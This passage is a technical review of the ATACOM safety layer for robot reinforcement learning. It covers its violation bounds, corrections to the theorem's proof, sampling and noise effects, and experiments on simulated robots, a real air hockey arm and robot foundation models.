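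Liu and colleagues state the result as a design rule. The designer chooses a tolerated residual η_c and then any gain λ ≥ gω/η_c. For a tolerated residual of 5 millimetres on the rail, λ must be at least 20 per second.

The equation for c also gives tighter bounds than the theorem. Its components do not interact, so cᵢ' = −λcᵢ + ∇kᵢ·d, and each constraint has its own bound, |∇kᵢ|ω/λ. For 21 constraints with gradients of length 1, |J_k| can be as large as √21, making the joint bound about 4.6 times as large as each individual bound. Individual bounds also keep their units, whereas |c| may combine radians of joint angle with metres of hand height.

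When a constraint depends on a person's position, the disturbance includes the error in the person's estimated velocity. Suppose the robot must keep a fixed distance from someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second. With λ = 10 per second, a layer that treats the person as stationary can let the robot come 14 centimetres too close. If the layer estimates the velocity to within 0.2 metres per second, the largest violation falls to 2 centimetres.

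For a robot controlled by acceleration, the layer enforces the combined constraint k* = ζ(k) + k' ≤ 0, and the bound applies to k*. In the wall example, with ζ(k) = κk and an unmodelled acceleration of at most ω, k* stays below ω/λ. This means k' ≤ −κk + ω/λ, so the position exceeds its limit by at most ω/(λκ). With ω = 1 metre per second squared, λ = 10 and κ = 2 per second, the largest violation is 5 centimetres.

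### Disturbances chosen by an adversary

The derivation uses only the size of d at each moment, so the bound holds whether the disturbance is constant, random or chosen by an adversary who knows the robot's state and the policy's next action. The adversary's best strategy is to push at full strength in the direction that increases k fastest. If the gradient is constant, as on the rail, this push produces a violation equal to the bound, so a tighter bound would require more information about d.

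This generality matters for learned policies because model error usually depends on what the policy does. A policy that earns reward for hitting a puck hard will keep using high speeds, where friction and motor lag make the model least accurate. The errors then stay in the same direction instead of averaging out, but the bound covers this case.

However, the limit ω must hold for every command the layer can issue. If the matrix G is wrong, the disturbance equals the error in G multiplied by the command. A larger λ can produce larger commands and so raise ω.

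Errors in the measured position add a separate term to the bound. If the sensor on the rail is off by at most e, the contraction term acts on c plus the sensor error, and the bound becomes ω/λ + e. A sensor error of up to 3 millimetres therefore raises the bound by 3 millimetres at any gain.

### Angeli's criterion

Liu and colleagues establish ISS by citing a theorem from a 1999 work by Angeli, listed as *A la LaSalle criteria for input-to-state stability*. An article that Angeli published in the same year, *Input-to-state stability of PD-controlled robotic systems* (1999), contains a criterion that fits this title. An ISS-Lyapunov function normally has to satisfy V' ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|d|), with a decrease that depends on the whole state. Angeli's criterion asks for a decrease in an output y = h(x) only:

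V' ≤ −α(|y|) + σ(|d|)

A damped spring with stretch x and speed ν shows why this helps. Let x' = ν and ν' = −x − ν + d, where d is the disturbance. The energy E = ½x² + ½ν² satisfies E' = −ν² + νd ≤ −½ν² + ½d², so friction removes energy only while the spring is moving. Without a disturbance, LaSalle's principle proves that the spring still comes to rest at x = 0, as it did for the pendulum, because the spring cannot stay stretched at zero speed. With a disturbance, the argument needs a quantitative version of that last fact.

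Angeli's criterion uses *input-output-to-state stability* (IOSS), a property due to Sontag and Wang:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ₁(sup |d|) + γ₂(sup |y|)

Under IOSS, if the disturbance and the output both stay small, the state eventually becomes small too. The spring has this property, because a large stretch soon causes a large speed unless a large force opposes it. An IOSS system is ISS if V satisfies the relaxed inequality. Angeli's *Asymptotic Characterizations of Integral Input-Output to State Stability* describes such properties as a way to extend LaSalle-type results to non-autonomous systems.

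The second condition, IOSS, cannot be dropped. The energy of the rotating arm with a sliding hand also satisfies a relaxed inequality, with the joint speeds as output, but the arm is not ISS, so it must lack IOSS. At a certain rotation speed, the centrifugal force on the hand balances the controller's pull at every extension, so bounded speeds do not imply a bounded extension.

Where J_u has full row rank, ATACOM does not need the criterion, because the inequality for V' already contains |c| and solving the linear equation gives the bound with its constants. The criterion could help where J_u loses rank. The decrease then depends only on Pc, the part of the residual that the controls can change, and Pc would serve as the output. But someone would first have to prove a version of IOSS for the distance to the constraint manifold, which Liu and colleagues do not attempt.

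### Corrections to the theorem

The theorem in the preprint gives two limits on the residual, |c|, that are easy to confuse. In the region of contraction, V ≤ η, the residual is at most √(2η), because V is half the square of |c|. With η = 0.005 square metres, the residual can be as large as 10 centimetres. A safety document should therefore quote √(2η) as the limit during the transient and η_c as the limit afterwards.

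The proof uses |k| ≤ |c| to get from the residual to the constraints. This is a mistake, because a robot well inside the safe set has a large |k| while c is zero. But the inequality does hold for violated constraints, and the theorem is about violations, so its conclusion still holds.

A more serious gap is that Liu and colleagues assume linearly independent gradients only on the boundary of the manifold, but their inequality for V' needs full row rank throughout V ≤ η. The planar robot that violates two constraints at the origin meets the assumption on the boundary, but even without a disturbance, V falls at the origin only half as fast as the inequality requires.

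One repair is to make the region smaller. J_u depends continuously on the state and the slack, and the manifold is compact, so J_u also has full row rank in some thin layer V ≤ η₀ around the manifold. If the robot starts in that layer and gω/λ is below √(2η₀), the residual cannot grow enough for the robot to leave, and the proof works. Another repair is to assume full row rank in the whole region. The printed assumptions do not guarantee either condition for an arbitrary η.

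The theorem is also weaker than standard ISS, which requires a bound for disturbances of every size. A disturbance with gω/λ above √(2η) can push the system out of the region of contraction, so the result is a form of ISS that holds only up to that threshold. The paper assumes that the undisturbed robot stays in a compact state space, but the proof needs the disturbed robot to stay there too, since a push could otherwise take it where the gradients exceed g.

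### Why a higher gain does not remove the violation

The formula gω/λ suggests that a high enough gain makes the violation negligible. But a digital controller measures the state, computes a command and holds it until the next measurement. If the period is T, the residual on the rail changes from one sample to the next by

c_next = (1 − λT)c + T·d̄

where d̄ is the average disturbance during the period. Each step multiplies the old residual by 1 − λT and adds at most Tω. Summing the geometric series gives a worst case of

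Tω/(1 − |1 − λT|)

for 0 < λT < 2. Up to λT = 1 this equals ω/λ, as in continuous time. Above that value the correction overshoots, and the bound becomes Tω/(2 − λT), which rises with the gain. For ω = 0.1 metres per second, the bounds are as follows:

| Gain λ, per second | Continuous time | Sampled at 50 Hz | Sampled at 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 50 | 2 mm | 2 mm | 2 mm |
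| 75 | 1.3 mm | 4 mm | 1.3 mm |
| 90 | 1.1 mm | 10 mm | 1.1 mm |
| 100 | 1 mm | no bound | 1 mm |

At 50 Hz the best gain is 50 per second, which gives a bound of 2 millimetres. The disturbance can push the robot this distance, Tω, between two measurements, and no gain gives a smaller bound. At λ = 90 the bound is 1 centimetre, the same as at λ = 10. At λ = 100 each correction flips the sign of the residual without shrinking it, so a disturbance that also changes sign at each step can make the residual grow without limit. Above 100 the residual grows even without a disturbance.

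A test with a steady push would miss the largest violation. At λ = 90, a constant disturbance leaves the robot 1.1 millimetres past the wall. Only a disturbance that changes sign at every sample brings it to 1 centimetre, and a vibrating gearbox might produce roughly that pattern. If each command takes effect one period late, the residual stops being bounded at λ = 50 instead of 100.

Sampling also lets some of the policy's action affect c'. The tangential term leaves c unchanged only at the moment of measurement, and while the layer holds the command, (x, μ) moves off the curved manifold. For a smooth manifold, the error per step is roughly proportional to T², so it acts like a disturbance proportional to T. Liu and colleagues leave a discrete-time theory to future work. Grüne (1999), in *Input-to-State Stability of Exponentially Stabilized Semilinear Control Systems with Inhomogeneous Perturbations*,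 derives a necessary and sufficient condition for sampled controllers in one class of systems to satisfy an ISS estimate with exponential decay and a gain proportional to the disturbance. The residual on the rail satisfies such an estimate whenever λT is below 2.

The figures in the table assume that the layer integrates the slack over time. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues instead resets the slack at every step to no less than a small tolerance, so the residual is never negative. For a single wall, this removes the outward half of the oscillation. If the policy proposes no movement, λ = 90 then leaves a violation of at most about 2 millimetres. A higher gain moves the robot back further. At λ = 200, a residual of 2 millimetres moves it back by 8 millimetres, which could be dangerous if there is another limit behind it.

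A drawback of the tolerance is that the policy keeps a little influence past the wall. Suppose the policy proposes 1 metre per second towards the wall, the tolerance is 1 millimetre, λ is 10 and the exponential slack function has β = 3. The motor still receives 3 millimetres per second of that proposal, and the robot stops 0.93 centimetres past the wall, within the theoretical bound of 1 centimetre. With β = 100, the motor receives about 10 centimetres per second, as much as the disturbance itself, and the robot stops almost 2 centimetres past the wall. The theoretical bound therefore fails for the algorithm if the slack function is steep and the tolerance is not small enough.

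### Safety margins

If some violation of the enforced constraint is unavoidable, engineers can enforce a stricter constraint than the one they need. The layer receives k(x) + m ≤ 0 instead of k(x) ≤ 0, where m is a *safety margin*. The disturbance can raise k + m to at most the ultimate bound, so if m is at least that large, k never exceeds zero. With m = 1 centimetre and λ = 10, the enforced limit for the robot on the rail is one centimetre in front of the wall, and in the worst case the robot just touches the wall.

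The margin also covers a robot that starts in the strip between the two limits. Its residual for the stricter constraint starts no higher than m, apart from the required small positive slack. The residual falls while it is above the ultimate bound and remains below the bound after crossing it. Engineers can use the individual bounds |∇kᵢ|ω/λ to set a different margin for each constraint. For example, with λ = 10 per second, a disturbance of 0.1 radians per second in a shoulder joint calls for a margin of 1 centimetre at a hand 1 metre away.

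Adding margins to the constraints shrinks the robot's workspace. An air hockey arm has to keep its mallet between an upper and a lower height, and a margin on both limits narrows this range by twice the margin. A robot 60 centimetres wide can pass through a 62-centimetre doorway, but margins of 1 centimetre on each side leave only the line through the middle admissible. On that line both constraints are active and their gradients point in opposite directions, so the rank assumption fails. Slightly larger margins leave no admissible position in the doorway.

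Since the margin has to cover the worst disturbance, most of it usually goes unused. If the wheels slip at 0.02 metres per second on an ordinary day and at 0.1 on a wet day, the robot keeps a margin of a centimetre every day, though 2 millimetres would be enough on most days. A better model, a more accurate sensor or a faster control loop can reduce the margin without losing the guarantee.

### Noise without a maximum

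In one test, Liu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to a simulated quadrotor. Their theorem does not cover this case because Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so no ω satisfies |d| ≤ ω. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres moves the robot on the rail at each of 50 steps per second. A push of more than 1 centimetre (five standard deviations) towards the wall then occurs about once every 19 hours. Over unlimited time, independent Gaussian noise exceeds any level with probability one, so no finite margin is enough.

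A bound can still hold with high probability for a finite time. The simplest way to get one is to choose a level that a single push exceeds with probability q. Over N steps, the chance that any push exceeds this level is at most Nq, and if none does, the worst-case bound applies. An hour at 50 Hz has 180,000 steps, so a q of about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ is enough for 99 percent confidence. This puts the level at 5.3 standard deviations, or 10.6 millimetres per step. With λ = 10, each step removes a fifth of the residual, so the bound is five times that level, or 53 millimetres.

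This is very cautious because it allows for the largest push at every step. Independent pushes partly cancel, and the residual on the rail is itself normally distributed, with a standard deviation of at most 3.3 millimetres. Applying the same 5.3 standard deviations to the residual gives 18 millimetres. This smaller figure depends on independence, so it doesn't apply to a gust that lasts a second and pushes the same way at 50 successive steps. The worst-case bound still covers such a gust if its strength is limited.

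### A probability guarantee for each step

Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, design their method for normally distributed noise and constraints that are linear in the state. They require the state to satisfy all constraints with at least a chosen probability p at every step up to a fixed final time. The real dynamics may be unknown and nonlinear, but the method needs a linear approximation of them, a bound on the approximation error, and the mean and covariance of the noise.

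On the rail, with the wall at position b, one step of their model is x_next = x + Tu + w. Here w is noise with mean zero and standard deviation s, and u is the policy's planned speed plus random exploration with standard deviation σ. The next position is then normally distributed around the predicted position x̂, with standard deviation S = √(s² + T²σ²). It lies on the safe side with probability Φ((b − x̂)/S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is at least q exactly when

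S ≤ (b − x̂)/Φ⁻¹(q)

If the linear approximation may be wrong by up to δ toward the wall, we also subtract δ from the distance b − x̂.

The method uses this inequality to choose between three kinds of input. If the inequality holds without exploration, the method applies the policy's input and adds as much exploration as the inequality allows. If the robot is in the safe set but the inequality fails, the method switches to a conservative input that keeps the robot safe with the required probability. If the robot is outside the safe set, the method applies a sequence of inputs that brings it back within a given number of steps with probability at least ξ.

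Suppose s = 2 millimetres, p = 0.99, the model is exact, the robot can return to safety in one step, and a run lasts 50 steps, or one second. Okawa and colleagues require ξ to be larger than p^(1/50), about 0.9998, so let ξ = 0.9999. From a safe state, step n must succeed with probability p/ξⁿ, which rises from 0.99 to about 0.995 over the run, so the predicted position must be 4.7 millimetres from the wall at the start and 5.1 at the end. From an unsafe state, the return input must put the predicted position 7.4 millimetres from the wall on the safe side. Both rules make the next state safe with probability at least 0.99, so the guarantee holds at every step.

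The amount of exploration allowed depends on how far the predicted position is from the wall. At the first step, a predicted position 1 centimetre from the wall permits a total standard deviation of 4.3 millimetres. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, so the policy may add exploration with a standard deviation of about 0.19 metres per second. If the predicted position is only 4.7 millimetres from the wall, the policy may add no exploration.

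A probability of 0.99 per step is a weak guarantee for a whole run, because at 50 Hz it permits an average of one violating step every two seconds. For a 99 percent chance of no violation during one second, each step must succeed with probability 0.9998, which raises the distance to 7.1 millimetres. The same chance over an hour requires 10.6 millimetres. The distance keeps growing slowly as the run gets longer.

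The bound on the approximation error is the hardest assumption to justify, because Okawa and colleagues require it to hold for all states and inputs. Wheel slip proportional to speed violates it unless the motor's speed is limited.

Other extensions of the constraint-manifold approach replace the maximum violation with a measure of risk. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ROSCOM*, use *value at risk*, the level that a loss exceeds only with a given probability. D-ATACOM, a variant described by Magliano and colleagues, uses *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst cases. For the residual on the rail, with a standard deviation of 3.3 millimetres, the 1 percent value at risk is 7.8 millimetres and the conditional value at risk is 8.9 millimetres. D-ATACOM has no formula for its constraints, so it learns a distribution of future violations under the current policy and adjusts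 a threshold during training to compensate for errors in that distribution. Its risk estimate can therefore be too low, particularly for rare, large disturbances missing from the training data.

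## Violations measured on simulated robots and a real air hockey arm

Comparing the violation bound gω/λ with a robot's behavior requires knowing the steepness g of the constraints, the size ω of the disturbance and the gain λ. Liu and colleagues run five experiments with ATACOM, four in simulation and one on a real arm. Violations are rare when the ATACOM layer has a good model and the robot can carry out its commands. But Liu and colleagues never measure ω, so the experiments do not test the bound.

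### A fixed obstacle

The simplest robot is a point in the plane that moves by velocity control. It has to reach a target without touching a round obstacle in the middle or leaving a rectangular area. The policy learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions partly random. The layer runs at 100 Hz. Liu and colleagues test the linear and exponential slack functions, each with four values of β from 0.3 to 10, and train 25 policies from different random seeds for each combination. Each of the 200 runs lasts a million steps, which adds up to about 23 days of simulated motion.

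No robot hit the obstacle during training, but the slack function affected how well the policies learned the task. They reached the target in time under every setting except the linear function with β = 0.3. With that setting, a robot near a single straight wall moves at 29 percent of the proposed speed at a distance of 1 metre and 3 percent at 10 centimetres, so it becomes very slow long before it is in danger. Exponential functions and higher values of β distort the actions less and led to better training results.

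The theory predicts no collisions here because the experiment satisfies nearly all its assumptions, so a collision would most likely have meant a programming error. The simulator follows x' = u, exactly as the layer assumes, so ω is zero. Sampling at 100 Hz also does little harm. With the steepest function tested, the exponential one with β = 10, a robot whose policy proposes 1 metre per second straight at a wall covers at most 11 percent of the remaining distance in one step. β would have to exceed about 90 before a single step could cross the wall. Along a round obstacle, a straight step even ends slightly further from the centre than it began.

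### Moving obstacles

The next experiment tests the layer without any learning. A hand-written rule steers the robot straight towards a target among two, six or ten obstacles, which either circle around fixed points or move at random. Their top speed is 50, 100 or 150 percent of the robot's. The layer receives the obstacles' exact velocities, estimates them from successive positions, or treats the obstacles as stationary. Liu and colleagues run 1,000 episodes per setting and count an episode as a success if the robot reaches the target without a collision within 1,000 steps. With ten obstacles, the success rates are as follows:

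| Motion and top speed of the obstacles | Exact velocity | Estimated velocity | Velocity ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed paths, 50% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Fixed paths, 100% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Fixed paths, 150% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Random motion, 50% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Random motion, 100% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Random motion, 150% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

With 1,000 episodes, chance explains differences of only a few percentage points, so the effect of the velocity information is real. When the layer does not use the obstacle's velocity, all of the obstacle's motion becomes a disturbance, and for the fastest obstacles ω is 1.5 times the robot's top speed.

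The estimates are also noisy. Liu and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the positions, and taking differences amplifies it. Over a single step of 0.01 seconds, the velocity error would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 units of distance per second. Averaging over more steps reduces this error but makes the estimate lag when an obstacle turns.

Fast obstacles on fixed paths cause more failures than randomly moving ones with the same top speed. This is probably because an obstacle moving in a circle keeps approaching from nearly the same direction for a while, whereas random movements partly cancel out. The violation bound assumes persistent motion, which is the worst case.

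The robot still collides when the layer has exact obstacle velocities, for two reasons. First, some obstacles are faster than the robot. An obstacle moving at 1.5 metres per second gains half a metre every second on a robot retreating at 1 metre per second. The layer can compute the speed needed to keep the distance constant, but the robot cannot reach it. Second, Liu and colleagues find that at equal speeds, where the failure rate is 10 percent, collisions happen when several constraints are active and no action satisfies them all.

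Two obstacles are enough to cause this. Suppose they close in on the robot from the left and the right at the same speed. Moving away from one brings the robot closer to the other, so the layer's least-squares compromise is to stay in the middle. A step up or down would help, but from exactly between the obstacles it barely changes either distance at first, so the layer does not command one. The layer would let the policy take that step, but the hand-written rule only ever heads for the target.

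Liu, the study's first author, makes a similar point about ATACOM in an article on the robotics site Robohub. A prey animal that avoids each predator at every moment can still end up surrounded by a group of them. Avoiding this requires planning ahead or using constraints that already exclude states from which escape is impossible, and ATACOM does neither by itself.

A robot can fail by crashing or by taking too long, so the success rates do not measure how often it crashes. With exact velocities, the average episode grows from 234 steps with two slow obstacles to 356 with ten fast ones on fixed paths, so detours take up a good part of the time limit. The theorem limits how deep a violation can be, which the success rates also do not measure.

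A smaller demonstration shows the effect of drift clipping on a robot that has a constant command and meets one obstacle crossing its path. The robot soon resumes its original direction with clipping, but follows the departing obstacle without it.

### A quadrotor in random noise

Liu and colleagues compare ATACOM with a barrier-function filter on a simulated quadrotor with Gaussian noise. The filter changes each proposed action as little as possible while limiting how fast h = −k may fall. The violation bound does not cover this noise because it is unbounded. Magliano and colleagues later simulated a similar task, with constraints on obstacles, position along three axes, and the speed of rotation about the vertical axis.

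A standard barrier filter restricts the robot even inside the safe set, contrary to Liu and colleagues, who explain the difference between the two methods by saying that the filter acts only after a violation. Their own discussion gives the filter's condition as h' ≥ −α(h), where α is a class K function, and this condition applies inside the safe set too. On the rail, with α(h) = λh, it is the speed cap, which slows the robot well before the wall.

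The description better fits ATACOM's contraction term, which does nothing until the robot reaches the limit. Before that point, ATACOM scales down the policy's action. Both methods therefore slow the robot before it reaches the limit and push it back afterwards. Under the same steady disturbance, with equal λ and a very small slack tolerance, the robot on the rail comes to rest about the same distance past the wall with either method.

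A filter can act too late when α is steep and sampling is slow. With λ = 100 and a control rate of 50 Hz, the filter still lets a robot 1.1 centimetres from the wall move at 1 metre per second. The robot travels 2 centimetres before the next measurement and ends up 0.9 centimetres past the wall. A steep slack function would cause the same problem in ATACOM.

The formula that Liu and colleagues print for the filter's optimisation problem leaves out α and only requires that k not increase. Taken literally, such a filter would stop the robot from approaching a wall from any distance and would not bring the robot back after a push, which is the opposite of a filter that acts only after a violation. The omission may be shorthand, but the two versions behave so differently under noise that a comparison has to specify which one it uses.

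Tuning could also determine which method has fewer violations. At 10 centimetres from a wall, if the proposed speed is 1 metre per second, ATACOM with an exponential slack function and β = 3 allows 0.33 metres per second. A filter with λ = 10 allows the full speed, and one with λ = 3 allows 0.3 metres per second. In either method, a more restrictive setting keeps the robot further from the wall, which leaves more room for noise. A fair test would match how strongly the two methods restrict motion near the limits, or compare their violations at equal task performance.

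Liu and colleagues' other arguments for ATACOM do not depend on this explanation. The layer avoids solving an optimisation at every step, and a learning algorithm can easily compute how the motor command changes with the policy's action. When noise pushes the robot into a state where no command satisfies every constraint, ATACOM still returns a least-squares command. A plain barrier filter has no solution there, so its designer has to add a fallback.

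### Air hockey with the wrong speed limit

In the air hockey task, a KUKA iiwa, an industrial arm with seven joints, has to hit a puck into the opponent's goal. Liu's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* divides the 21 constraints into 14 joint limits, five limits that keep the mallet on the table surface and within its boundary, and two that keep the elbow and wrist clear of the table. The policy chooses joint velocities 50 times a second. Software interpolates between them, and a tracking controller turns the result into motor torques 1,000 times a second.

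To create a mismatch, Liu and colleagues set the top joint speed that the layer assumes to 50, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 or 150 percent of its true value. For each setting, they train five policies for 3 million steps and evaluate each one over 1,000 episodes. Higher assumed speeds lead to faster shots and more goals, but also to more violations, especially above 100 percent.

The reason is that the tracking controller limits each joint's commanded speed to what that joint can reach. Suppose the mallet's height rises by 1 metre per radian of the shoulder and half a metre per radian of the elbow. To move the mallet at constant height, the layer commands 0.6 radians per second at the shoulder and −1.2 at the elbow. If no joint can exceed 1 radian per second, the elbow turns at only −1 and the mallet rises at 0.1 metres per second. Slowing both joints by the same factor would have kept the height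 constant. If the layer assumes too low a top speed, the joints can always follow its commands, and the arm only plays more slowly.

This experiment therefore tests the assumption that the motors can execute the command. In principle, the lost speed counts as a disturbance, but losing it can also remove part of the contraction term, which the bound assumes acts in full. If the layer's speed limit is set higher than the arm's real limit, the layer may respond to a violation by commanding a correction that the arm cannot deliver.

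With the correct speed limit, 0.1 percent of episodes contain a violation. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the low control frequency and the tracking error. Both are disturbances in the theorem's sense, and the theorem allows small violations whenever ω is above zero. The violation rate cannot confirm or contradict a bound on distance, because an episode counts the same whether the mallet exceeds its height limit by a tenth of a millimetre or by 5 centimetres.

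### Learning on the real arm

The trained policy scored in 87 percent of episodes in simulation (slides by Liu and colleagues give 86) but in 12 percent on the real arm. On the real arm it still hit the puck hard, at 0.97 metres per second, but in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulator and reality in how the arm tracks its commands and how the puck moves.

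Training from scratch on the arm would have taken more than 100 hours, so training started from the policy learned in simulation. A motion-tracking system measured the puck's position and speed, and a second robot arm with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each shot. The first 100 episodes took about 48 minutes and were used only to correct the value function, the part of the learning algorithm that predicts future reward. Its predictions from simulation were so far off that updating the policy immediately would have quickly ruined it. After these episodes, the algorithm updated the policy at the end of each episode. All 3,000 episodes took about 24 hours.

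The learned policy's success rate rose to 38 percent after 1,500 episodes and 71 percent after 3,000. A planner that computes each shot by optimisation reached 30 percent. Each figure comes from 100 evaluation episodes and has a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points, which is small compared with the final 41-point gap between the policy and the planner. The planner played faster shots, at 1.23 metres per second compared with 0.97 for the policy, because it optimises for speed. Unlike the policy, it did not adapt to the table's uneven air flow, which made the puck drift more on the right side.

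The maximum violation in the evaluation episodes stayed near zero, on a plot scaled in thousandths. A value of 0.004 means 4 millimetres for the mallet or about a quarter of a degree for a joint. This result is meaningful for the mallet's height, because the arm has to keep the mallet on the table surface and so works close to its height limits for much of each shot. The elbow and wrist limits may have mattered much less, and a constraint the arm never approaches gives no evidence about the layer.

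A small disturbance to the arm could explain the fall from 87 to 12 percent, so the fall doesn't show that the arm stayed safe under a large one. All 21 constraints depend only on the arm's joint angles. Unexpected drift of the puck ruins a shot without moving the mallet towards a limit, so it adds nothing to ω. Only the arm's tracking error adds to ω, and a small error in the mallet's angle is enough to miss a goal.

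The policy's commands were also milder than the theorem requires. A filter mixed 30 percent of each new action with 70 percent of the previous command, so a sudden change reached 83 percent of its full effect after about five steps, or a tenth of a second. Smoother commands are easier for the arm to track, which reduces the disturbance. The learning algorithm also lowered its target for randomness during training, so less exploration was required towards the end.

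Liu and colleagues describe ATACOM as the first method to improve a real robot's performance while "ensuring safety at every timestep". The arm completed 3,000 episodes and became much better at the task, which supports the claim of improvement. However, the violation plot covers only the 100 evaluation episodes after every 500 training episodes, and the random exploratory actions that a safety layer exists to handle occur mostly in the training episodes. Even for the evaluations, if none of 100 independent episodes exceeds a given level of violation, the true rate of such episodes could still be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

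### Comparing a violation with the bound

Checking the theorem would require a predicted violation for the same robot and run. Liu and colleagues list the learning rates, the slack functions and the slack tolerance of one millionth, but not λ, and they report no ω for any experiment. Without these numbers, gω/λ could be half a millimetre or half a metre on the real arm, and a maximum violation near zero would be consistent with either.

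The observed violation gives only a lower limit on the disturbance ω, so it cannot replace the missing measurement. On the rail in continuous time, the robot gets 4 millimetres past the wall only if the disturbance reaches at least λ times 4 millimetres, or 0.04 metres per second for λ = 10. Setting a safety margin requires an upper limit, which a quiet test run does not provide because a person may bump into the arm the next day.

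Engineers could collect the missing data with the equipment already in use. The arm's joint sensors measure each joint's actual speed, and subtracting the commanded speed gives the disturbance at each moment. Engineers could then multiply the largest disturbance from one set of episodes by the gradient of each constraint and divide by λ to predict the largest violation in another set, as long as the disturbance in that set is no larger. The prediction should also include the effect of sampling at 50 Hz.

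A stricter test would vary the quantities in the formula. If a steady push holds the mallet past a limit and the motors can still deliver the correction, halving λ should double the violation, and so should doubling the disturbance. The moving-obstacle experiment comes closest to this because it varies the velocity error from zero to the obstacle's full speed. Recording the smallest distance to an obstacle in each episode, along with λ, would have made it a direct test of the bound for the slow obstacles, which the robot can outrun.

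## The same safety layer on a foundation model and on teams of robots

ATACOM's guarantee does not depend on the policy, because the proposed action drops out of the equation for the residual c = k(x) + μ. Engineers can therefore attach the layer to a policy they did not train and cannot inspect. The guarantee requires a correct formula for each constraint and knowledge of how everything in that formula moves. Both are harder to obtain when the constraints come from camera images or when the obstacles are other robots.

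### A slow policy behind a fast layer

*Robot foundation models* are large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the banana and put it in the box", into robot movements. They learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. A model may cause a collision even if no demonstration contains one, because it imitates imperfectly and meets situations that the demonstrations don't cover. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) attach the ATACOM safety layer to two such models, π0 and OCTO. They fine-tune both on demonstrations of the test tasks recorded without the layer, so neither model has to learn to work with it.

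π0 outputs joint velocities 15 times a second, while the layer runs at 60 Hz. (For OCTO the rates are 12.5 and 50 Hz.) The layer holds each action for four of its own steps. At every step it recomputes the drift compensation, the contraction term and the basis B from the current joint angles, so one action can produce four different motor commands as the arm approaches the table.

The violation bound depends on the faster of the two rates, which is the safety layer's. On the rail, the smallest bound any gain can give is Tω, where T is the layer's period. For ω = 0.1 metres per second, that is 6.7 millimetres at 15 Hz and 1.7 millimetres at 60 Hz. An outdated action does not weaken the bound, but it can make the robot fail its task. π0 predicts 32 actions at a time, enough for about two seconds.

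### Constraints from camera images

Joint limits and the edges of the workspace are known in advance, but the system has to detect obstacles on the table. Tölle and colleagues do this with SAM2, a network that outlines objects in images. They use depth cameras to turn the outlines into points in space, and the software fits the smallest box around each object. Virtual spheres cover the parts of the arm that might hit something. For each pair of a sphere and a box, one constraint requires the distance between them to stay positive.

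An error in the estimated constraint adds to the bound just as a sensor error does on the rail. If the layer's estimate k̂ is too low by at most e, the theorem still limits k̂ to gω/λ, and the true constraint k satisfies

k(x) ≤ gω/λ + e

If the disturbance allows a violation of 1 centimetre and the software places the front of a box 2 centimetres too far back, the arm may go 3 centimetres too far. This can be corrected with a safety margin of at least e, or by deliberately making the boxes too large.

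A moving object makes e larger. A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second is 5 centimetres ahead of a box that is 0.1 seconds old. When the software corrects the box, k̂ jumps, and the contraction term treats the jump like any other violation. If the camera misses an object, there is no constraint for it, so the theorem offers no protection. Tölle and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on "proper constraint evaluation", a condition that covers all these cases.

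The paper's distance formula adds an error of its own. It measures the distance to the box from the point on the sphere closest to the box's centre, rather than the point closest to the box. For a sphere with a radius of 5 centimetres resting on one end of a box 60 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high, the formula gives a gap of 3.4 centimetres, even though the two are touching.

The computed distance is also never negative, so the constraint −distance ≤ 0 holds even when the arm is inside the box. There the distance and its gradient are zero everywhere, so the contraction term has no effect and this constraint no longer slows the policy's action. Because the algorithm never lets a slack fall below a small tolerance, a policy that keeps pushing the arm towards the box eventually moves it inside. Subtracting the radius from the distance between the sphere's centre and the box corrects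 both faults, as long as the centre stays outside the box. The code may already do this, since the experiments with the layer produced no collisions.

### Results with π0 and OCTO

For the first experiment, Tölle and colleagues recorded 300 demonstrations on a Franka arm and tested π0 on three tasks. In the easy task, the arm picks up a plastic fruit and may hit the table. In the medium one, it picks up a tennis ball about 10 centimetres from a large cardboard box. In the hard one, the workspace contains up to three obstacles.

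All trajectories were safe with the layer, whereas without it the arm often hit the table in the easy task and knocked over obstacles in the medium and hard tasks. The layer raised the success rate in the easy task because the arm grasps better when it does not hit the table. It lowered the success rate in the other two tasks, most clearly in the hard one. With the layer, the average time for a successful attempt fell from 26 to 24 seconds in the easy task, rose from 23 to 30 in the medium task and stayed at 22 in the hard task.

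Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes themselves to make sure they were reliable, so these trials test the layer with a small e and provide little evidence about perception error. A system that finds its own obstacles would first need a measured upper limit on e.

In the second experiment, OCTO played air hockey on a simulated KUKA arm after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations. Tölle and colleagues evaluated each stage of the fine-tuning over 500 episodes and recorded the largest constraint violation. OCTO stayed within the limits at every stage with the safety layer, but broke them heavily throughout without it, even though the demonstrations were safe. Success rates were similar with and without the layer.

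Zero violations in 500 episodes is consistent with the earlier air hockey tests, in which 0.1 percent of episodes had a violation. At that rate, about 60 percent of 500-episode runs would have no violations. Tölle and colleagues also ran the protected policy on a real table, where they considered OCTO too dangerous to run without the layer. A motion-tracking system located the puck, and a simulator generated the image that OCTO received. The constraints depended only on the arm's joint angles, so this test did not involve perceived obstacles either.

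### One layer for each robot in a team

For a single robot, other moving objects are part of the environment, but in a team they are robots that run the same safety layer and react to one another. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives each robot its own layer. Every eight steps, a learned planner sets each robot a nearby target. A simple controller steers the robot towards the target, and the layer corrects the controller's command.

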